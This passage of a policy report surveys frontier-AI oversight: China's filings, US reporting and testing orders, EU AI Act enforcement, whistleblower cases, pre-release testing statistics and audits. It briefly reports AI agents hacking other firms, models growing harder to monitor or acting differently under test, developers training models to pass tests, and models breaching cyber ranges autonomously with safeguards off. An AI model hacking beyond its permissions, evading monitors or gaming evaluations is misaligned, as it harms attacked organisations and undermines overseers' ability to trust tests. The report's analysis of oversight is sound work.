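A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment. Staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions and samples the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

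China's regulator receives test results and information about training data before the public can use a service. It can also order changes, have the service suspended, and ask the company to explain its data and algorithms. Chinese officials call the procedure a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company that has not completed it cannot safely launch.

By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 completed filings, 238 of them from that year. The total reached 346 by 31 March 2025. Companies that built products on a model someone else had already filed could use a simpler local procedure, and 105 products went through it in 2024.

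These figures show that officials can process hundreds of filings before release. They are weaker evidence that such a system would catch the dangers that worried Western researchers. The technical document's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". The rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could use an extremely capable hacking model in private for months without having to make this filing.

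### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The United States required reports earlier in a model's life. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies that were training the largest models or planned to. These companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected those activities, say who owned and held the model's weights, and report the results of *red-team* tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

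Biden had no AI law to base this duty on, so he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed it during the Korean War to help presidents secure military supplies. One section lets the government demand information from industry, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey defence suppliers. Critics thought that imposing an ongoing duty on AI companies stretched a law about military production too far. Supporters could answer that officials were only asking for information, as they had from makers of other technologies with military uses.

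The order did not let the department approve or block a model. A company that refused to report risked criminal penalties under the 1950 act, but the maximum fine was only $10,000. Individuals could also face up to a year in prison. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order also did not specify exactly what the reports should contain or what form they should take.

In early 2024, the department began requiring some developers to report. That September, it proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a company would say whether it planned a training run above the threshold, or a sufficiently large cluster, within the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials might therefore learn about a model six months before its training began, far earlier than under the Chinese system. The department expected the rule to affect no more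 than 15 companies and to require about 5,000 hours of work a year in total.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the department never made the proposed rule final. The department had published no count of the reports it received, so outsiders cannot tell how useful they were. A duty that rests on a president's order is fragile because a later president can revoke it alone, while repealing a statute requires Congress to pass another law.

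### The EU's duties and code of practice

In the EU, reporting is one of many duties that developers of general-purpose models have had since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. All developers of these models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, though most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

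Most of the technical documentation stays with the company until the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer's first notice about a systemic-risk model only has to include enough information to show that the model meets the condition for that category. For a model that crosses the compute threshold, this could be little more than the estimate of training compute.

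The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. An outsider could check such a list for gaps against Epoch AI's estimate of 33 models above the threshold by mid-2025. The final act dropped the plan for a public database entry on each foundation model, which brought it closer to the confidential system that Hadfield and colleagues preferred.

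The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains more detailed reporting commitments. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter give the AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks. For each systemic-risk model, they also submit a report with their test results, their safeguards and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

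The model report is due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. In some circumstances the company can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. Officials may know for months that a powerful model is coming but receive the evidence about its safety on the day of release. They can act on that evidence afterwards, but the code gives them no review period before release.

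Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it complies. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. Elon Musk's AI company had accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

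The table compares the registry proposed in 2023 with the systems governments built.

| System | What the authority receives | When | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US registry (2023) | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Before anyone lawfully uses the model | Remove a model from the registry for deceptive or inadequate disclosure |
| China's filing rules | Security assessment, details of the algorithm and data | Before public release | Withhold acceptance; order changes; have the service suspended |
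| US executive order (revoked) | Training plans, security measures, red-team results | From the planning of a training run | Ask further questions; seek penalties for failing to report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice of a systemic-risk model; safety framework and model report; other documents on request | Notice within two weeks of learning the model will qualify; model report around release | Test the model; order changes or withdrawal; impose fines |

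### Enforcement in Europe

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise developers for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require companies to correct problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times the largest penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can also interview staff and cut off a company's access to the EU market.

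The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the earlier approach had been very cooperative. Mätzler took the requests as a sign that officials now expected companies to have their documents ready.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people, or AI systems, from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. She did not name the companies. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules,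 including some that had not published the required summary of training data.

A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. This improves on voluntary disclosure, where a company that stays silent risks at most some embarrassment. But the duty to publish summaries of training data was not enough without a credible penalty. A year after it began, Euractiv found that many developers had published only thin summaries or none at all.

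Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a report that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms that summer. Lawyers disagreed about whether the act applied. One difficulty is that the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had blamed the Hugging Face attack chiefly on an internal research model. Under Commission guidelines, however, a developer's duties for a model with systemic risk cover its whole life, including development, if the developer intends to market it.

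According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Four months after its powers began, the Commission was known to have enforced these duties mostly by asking questions.

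### Employees as a check on company reports

An employee may know that a company's report left out a failed test or described a safeguard that the company had not yet installed. Whistleblower protection is meant to make it safer for that employee to tell the authorities.

AI companies have had considerable power to discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

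SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, or to punish them for it. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

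Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates on their response to the person who made the report, and inform the company's officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

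The main weakness of these protections is that they exclude contractors, whom AI companies use for a good deal of testing, and engineers who see a problem outside their own work. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more widely when they report a suspected breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law.

Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reported that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers could use the EU's tool from the end of November 2025, anonymously if they wished. But the EU's general law against retaliation did not cover people who reported breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026, so for the first eight months they had to rely mainly on secrecy for protection.

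### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. By the start of October 2026, the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

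On 9 October, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but did not say what the information was. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave a very different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three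 for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three also feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have acted out of concern for safety and still broken a reasonable rule about confidential material. A company could also enforce such a rule strictly against people whose warnings had become inconvenient. Without the investigation's findings or the messages, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

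The case also exposes a gap in SB 53. The act protects employees who disclose dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right person inside the company, but it does not cover disclosures to METR, which is a private non-profit. An employee who told METR about a danger would probably need to have told one of the other recipients as well to be protected. Outside evaluators depend on employees who will speak to them frankly. Legislators could extend protection to disclosures made to approved evaluators, with rules on what employees may share so that companies could still guard their trade secrets.

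### Leaks and the use of reports against developers

McKernon and colleagues warned that a leak from a registry could reveal training methods to people without the knowledge to use them safely, or encourage companies to race one another. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 registry would hold model weights, so a thief could not copy a model from either, but a good description of a company's training methods would still help a competitor.

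Government systems are also vulnerable to such attacks. In January 2024, hackers broke into an online system where the American cybersecurity agency CISA kept security plans from chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied the plans, but still had to warn the plants that their information might have been exposed.

Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each kind of information only to the officials who need it. For instance, a biosecurity agency might receive test results about pathogens, while another office might receive the details of computing clusters. This limits what any one break-in can reveal, but it also makes it harder for an official to notice a pattern that appears only when the information is combined.

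Companies also have reason to be cautious because a frank report about a danger could become evidence against them in court. Kolt and colleagues suggested a *safe harbour*, a rule protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. Such a rule could reasonably stop a claimant from using the report itself, but a wider rule might let a company escape responsibility for harm just because it had told an official about the danger first.

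### False and empty reports

A developer can mislead a regulator by accident or on purpose, or it may have nothing useful to report. Kolt and colleagues pointed out that a duty to disclose test results could discourage a company from testing thoroughly, because it could avoid having alarming results to report by not running the tests. A reporting law can counter this by requiring every covered developer to run specified tests. The 2024 registry plan left such requirements to later laws.

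Penalties help with deliberate lies if someone discovers them. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. But in November 2026, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the act's most demanding duties depended on companies' own declarations. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, they urged the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about compute and test results itself.

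Some claims would be easier to check than others. A cloud provider's records could confirm roughly how much computing power a developer bought. To check a claim that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, a government would need access to the model and people who know how to test it.

### The cost to small developers

Preparing reports takes staff time whatever a company's size, so the same form is a greater burden on a small firm. Most of the proposals dealt with this by covering only very large models. The American scheme's threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and a company that can pay for a training run above that size can also afford a few hundred hours of paperwork a year. The scheme would therefore have cost small developers almost nothing.

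The concern is stronger in the EU, where some duties begin at a much lower threshold and Epoch AI counted hundreds of models above it. Developers based outside the EU generally also have to appoint a representative there. McKernon and colleagues feared that registries might eventually cover start-ups too, as more companies became able to build frontier models. Their proposals to group similar models and to use the same forms in different countries would help small firms most, though neither would remove the cost of testing a model properly.

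### Whether anyone can read the reports

An agency needs enough people who can understand the reports and respond in time. Kolt and colleagues thought it should also be able to keep secrets, have legal authority to act, and be independent enough to use that authority impartially. They expected governments to need considerable time to develop all of this.

The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to Soares. The AI safety team had 38 people, and the team for regulation and compliance had 34. If the safety team worked only on the 12 developers that Epoch AI found above the systemic-risk threshold in mid-2025, it would have about three people for each. That might be enough to read their reports carefully, but probably not to investigate several developers at once.

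McNeil reported that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies, but Soares reported that the 38 posts were only a proposal and depended on the 2027 budget. The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), though an advisory panel cannot replace full-time investigators.

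Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for strong enforcement, estimated that about 35 people were working on enforcement. She wanted them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. This would make better use of scarce staff, but it would leave less time to deal with dozens of other developers whose copyright summaries were missing or lacked detail.

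Hadfield and colleagues hoped a registry would build expertise in government. It may do so over several years, as officials read reports and learn to recognize evasive answers. But until an agency can test a model itself, its staff will have to take the developer's reported results largely on trust.

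## Government testing before release

A government can check what a developer reports about a model by running its own tests. For example, its staff might ask the model to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. Before release, however, only the developer has the model. Britain and the United States have relied mainly on companies agreeing to give access, whereas the European Commission has been able to demand it since August 2026.

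### What testers and developers have to agree

Developers build a model in stages, so testers may receive any of several versions. After the main training run, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The finished product also has filters that block some questions and answers. Testing that product shows what an ordinary customer could get from it, but reveals much less about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. Testers looking for dangerous abilities therefore often ask for a version with some safeguards removed. They also need to know whether the developer will keep training the model after handing it over, because their results may not hold for the released version.

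Testers may have access only to the interface a customer would use, where they send questions and read answers. They can learn more if they can also read the model's written reasoning, connect the model to tools or fine-tune it to bring out hidden skills.

Testers need time to adapt their tests to a new model and enough computation to find out what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 through simulated cyberattacks. Letting a model process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the test. Testers who stop early may therefore conclude that a model can't do something that a criminal could get it to do by running it for longer.

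The two sides also have to agree on what to measure, who will see the results and what happens if they are bad. Officials might measure a model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards, or its behaviour when nobody has asked it to do harm. They could report only to the company, share their findings with allied governments or publish them. A bad result might legally block the release, or the company might be free to ignore it.

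### The original design

In May 2023, 21 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), a plan that dealt with most of these choices. It focused on disasters that might kill tens of thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It proposed *dangerous capability evaluations* to test whether a model could cause such harm, and *alignment evaluations* to test whether it would tend to.

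"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine dangerous capabilities that a model might have: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, obtaining weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own. A developer that wanted to release such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model would behave as intended.

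Under this plan, the developer would first test smaller models and try to predict the results for the larger model. It would test again at intervals during training, and worrying results could justify pausing the run. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing throughout development because tests of the finished model may reveal little about the underlying model, especially after safety training. They also wanted the model tested with and without the tools and filters used with it in a product.

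Industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release, including a minimum period for outside testers. The developer would share its risk assessment for criticism, then release the model gradually and keep the ability to withdraw it. It would also test major updates. Even internal use of a highly capable model might require tests first, for instance to see whether a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into software.

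The plan by Shevlane and colleagues gave governments a fairly small part in the testing itself and did not include a state laboratory. They thought nothing could replace the developer's own tests, since its staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers and auditors would add to those tests. Policymakers would receive reports, make audits compulsory and establish that nobody should release a model posing extreme risks. In a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator.

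Shevlane and colleagues also described ways testing could backfire. Published results might encourage someone to build a weapon, and a company that learned from shared results that it had fallen behind might be tempted to cut corners. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests. The group compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggested that testers keep some of their tests private.

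### From company promises to government institutes

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Eight more companies made similar promises in September. The commitments covered biological and cyber risks, among others, but set no minimum testing period and did not guarantee the government access to any model. A company could also release a model regardless of its test results.

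At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, leading developers and a smaller group of governments, not including China, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued against relying on companies to judge the safety of their own models.

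Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In April 2024, the two governments agreed to develop tests together. The British institute published its first results that May, for five unnamed models that were already public. All five remained highly vulnerable to simple methods of bypassing their safeguards.

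Access before release came more slowly. In June 2024, Anthropic reported that it had given the UK AI Safety Institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that the institute had shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute. That August, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.

The first model the institutes tested together before release was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and they tested its safeguards, which testers could routinely get round. Anthropic released the model on 22 October and the institutes published their report on 19 November. They also tested OpenAI's o1 and published the results in December, about two weeks after its release. Anthropic and OpenAI could learn of problems in time to fix them, but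 the public could read about the tests only after the models were on sale.

Government testing has led companies to fix flaws in their products. In September 2025, OpenAI described two flaws that U.S. government testers had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer during a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It had also given British government testers prototypes without some of the usual safeguards, and the testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Testers with only a customer's access would probably have found fewer weaknesses.

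### Late and limited access

Because access was voluntary, companies largely decided when to give it. In June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let the British institute test new models before release. Companies worried about how long the tests would take, and some did not want separate tests in several countries.

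In another dispute, Time reported in August 2025 that Google had given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model that March. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. In Seoul, companies had agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which made it hard to say whether a company had broken the commitment.

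Some testers complained that they had too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate some models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automation can save time on familiar tests, but it helps less in finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

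A company that waits for outside testers also risks losing customers to a rival that does not. The Future of Life Institute hoped a joint pause would solve the same problem. A common minimum testing period would reduce that risk, but only if it applied to all the main competitors.

### How much a clean result tells officials

The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a new model has a particular dangerous capability. Their test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that do not. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

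| | Test finds the capability | Test finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Model does not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A clean result leaves a 1.2% chance that the model is dangerous (10 out of 865). After a positive result, the chance is about 30% (40 out of 135). In general, the risk that remains after a clean result is:

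p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance, before the test, that a model is dangerous, d is the share of dangerous models that the test detects, and f is the false alarm rate.

If the company gives testers so little time that they detect only 40% of dangerous models, they would miss 30 of the 50, and a clean result would leave a risk of 3.4% (30 out of 885). The shorter test would reduce the risk by about a third, compared with more than three-quarters for the longer one. After a clean result on either test, the company could truthfully announce that government experts had tested the model and found nothing.

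In this example, about 30% of the models that fail the test have the dangerous capability, which is a reason not to ban every model that fails. Officials should usually test further before drawing conclusions. If the false alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%, a model that failed would have an 81% chance of having the capability, while the risk from a model that passed would barely change.

Hacking tests are probably less likely to give false alarms than quizzes about pathogens, because a model that breaks into a realistic network has demonstrated the skill. A model that answers questions about pathogens may still be unable to help someone make a weapon.

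A second test helps if it can catch what the first one missed. Two clean results from independent tests with the original error rates would leave a risk of about 0.3%. But if neither team knows how to draw out a capability, both will miss it, and the second test will add very little.

Real testers don't know their error rates this precisely. To measure them, they would need to try their methods on many models already known to have the capability, and for the most dangerous skills such models may not exist. Tests before release also can't cover abilities that users bring out later, and models may behave differently when tested. Shevlane and colleagues warned that people might trust evaluations too much and release a risky model as a result.

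### The December 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which testers can safely attempt an attack. Zero Energy was the hardest in a series of hard ranges that the institute had built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. It had stronger security controls than an earlier range, The Last Ones, and the designers had not deliberately planted a way in.

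Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The estimated median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra also broke in without help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The result is hard to attribute to luck, even with only 12 runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

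The test conditions limit what the result means for real companies. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the tests did not measure what a customer could do with the public version. They are a better guide to the damage someone could do with a stolen model or by getting round the safeguards. A setup error also gave the models a head start, so the network looked easier to break into than it was.

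No security team was watching the network either. The AI Security Institute had acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms. In a real company, someone might notice the intrusion and stop it. But an attacker who pays $168 per attempt can afford to try many companies.

Progress on these tests had been fast. In the AI Security Institute's study of models released up to February 2026, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them. It also solved 73% of the institute's separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Testers have to keep building harder simulations, because one that every new model completes can't be used to tell which model is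 the most capable.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that its preliminary tests could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached the "Critical" cyber level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI later rated both Astra models Critical, and the institute considered its own results consistent with that rating.

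The institute published its findings after GPT-6.2 Astra had become available to the public. The publication date does not show whether the institute tested the model before release, so the case is good evidence of the model's abilities but not of whether government testing affected OpenAI's decision to release it. The results were still useful to network defenders. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

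### The American order of June 2026

President Trump, who had revoked Biden's reporting duty, signed an order on early access to powerful models on 2 June 2026. He had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. TechTarget noted reports that that draft would have given the government 90 days with a model.

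The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a testing process and a voluntary framework. The process uses secret tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

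The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although many accounts describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, government access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. If partners and the public received the model on the same day, officials would have at most 30 days. The order sets no minimum, so a company could offer two days of access and still be taking part.

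Shevlane and colleagues worried that developers might train their models to pass the tests, and keeping the tests secret makes that harder. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the tests are any good. The process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify. The window also comes too late to cover much of a developer's internal use.

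The table compares the 2023 design with the two American arrangements for access before release.

| | 2023 research design | US agreements of 2024 | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Models throughout development, with and without tools and filters | Major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Models that pass a secret cyber threshold |
| Time | A minimum set by regulation or industry standards | No public minimum | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
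| What testers measure | Nine dangerous capabilities, and alignment | Capabilities and safety risks | Cyber capabilities |
| Who sees the results | Regulators, auditors and researchers; sometimes the public | The company and the institutes; some public reports | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Power to delay release | Yes, for extreme risks | No | No |

### A framework the public has not seen

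On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House held a closed meeting about it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Officials shared the details only with companies that attended. Some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may have been less final than the official had suggested.

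For now, the government would not ask developers of open-weight models to take part. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported this exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption spares smaller developers some work, but it leaves out the models for which early information matters most, since nobody can withdraw them once they are released. It makes more sense if open models stay well behind the frontier, though even then the NSA could have tested them against its threshold before excluding them.

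The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. Start-ups cannot easily plan releases around rules they haven't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy helped the large companies that had seen the rules, since the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

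The framework had not been published by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its institute depends on American companies for most of the models it tests.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of early December 2026, no public version of the framework was known to exist.

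### Whether the order amounts to licensing

Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order rules out a formal one, as nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. It also sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part.

Events in June 2026 partly support Conner's description. According to 高, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive in the middle of the month that forced it to take two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the partners one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described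 a system of "soft compliance", in which a company could not really refuse once the White House had decided that a model threatened national security.

These events are compatible with the order's text because its ban on licensing limits only what that section of the order authorises. It does not take away powers the government has under other laws, such as the export controls officials used against Anthropic. A developer deciding whether to offer a model for voluntary testing would reasonably consider what had happened to Anthropic.

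Companies may also feel commercial pressure to take part. TechTarget suggested that participation might be an unofficial requirement for firms with government contracts. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but thought it created significant institutions, including a review window managed by the government. Another law firm, Skadden, advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release plans. It also thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

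This is evidence that some companies could not release some models freely in the summer of 2026. It does not show that every developer of a covered model needs permission, as a licence would require. The exemption for open-weight models also fits poorly with a general licensing system. The administration has continued to favour voluntary arrangements, including the September accord on audits described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

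Informal pressure is worse for developers than a formal licence in one respect, because a licensing law can set published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted Congress to write clear rules instead of leaving companies to follow changing instructions from the administration. Publishing the framework would answer part of their complaint, since developers could see what the government expects of them and what happens if they decline.

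## Independent audits

A government that cannot test every model itself can have outsiders check the developers' work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, Sam Altman and nearly all the specialists who answered that spring's survey wanted independent audits. But people use the word "audit" for anything from a few weeks of testing on a customer's interface to years of access to a company's files.

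### The parts of an audit

An audit needs a standard, evidence, an assessor, a conclusion and a consequence. Suppose a developer has promised not to let its staff use a new model until it has tested the model's hacking skills. The promise is the standard. The evidence might include the test results and logs of when staff first used the model. The assessor, an outside firm, then concludes that the developer kept its promise, that it broke it, or that its records are too poor to tell. If the developer broke its promise, a regulator might fine it or a customer might cancel a contract.

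Auditors need a standard for judging test results. Britain's AI Security Institute can measure how far a model gets into a practice network, but the result doesn't show whether the developer did anything wrong. Judging that requires deciding what safeguards a model with such skills needs. An audit is harder to defend when it lacks a standard than when it lacks an official consequence, because without a standard the assessor can call almost any result satisfactory. Insurers, corporate buyers and other readers can still act on an audit that has no official consequence.

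### Companies, models and applications

In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed separate audits of the company that develops a model, the model itself and the products that people build with it. A *governance audit* examines how the company makes decisions, manages risk and keeps records. A *model audit* takes place before release, when nobody knows all the ways people will use the model, so it measures general properties such as accuracy, robustness and security. An *application audit* examines a particular product, including whether it does its job lawfully and how it affects people over time.

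One firm might use another firm's language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. A model audit might find that the model associates nursing with women. An application audit could show whether the tool ranks male nurses lower as a result. A governance audit could reveal whether the model's developer knew about the bias and released the model anyway.

Mökander and colleagues wanted auditors to share their findings with one another, because each audit leaves gaps that another can fill. They also acknowledged that good methods for many of these audits did not yet exist. Most of the 2023 proposals concentrated on the model, but a model audit would probably not have examined how OpenAI's staff handled a security alert, which contributed a good deal to the Hugging Face attack three years later.

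### What access lets an auditor find

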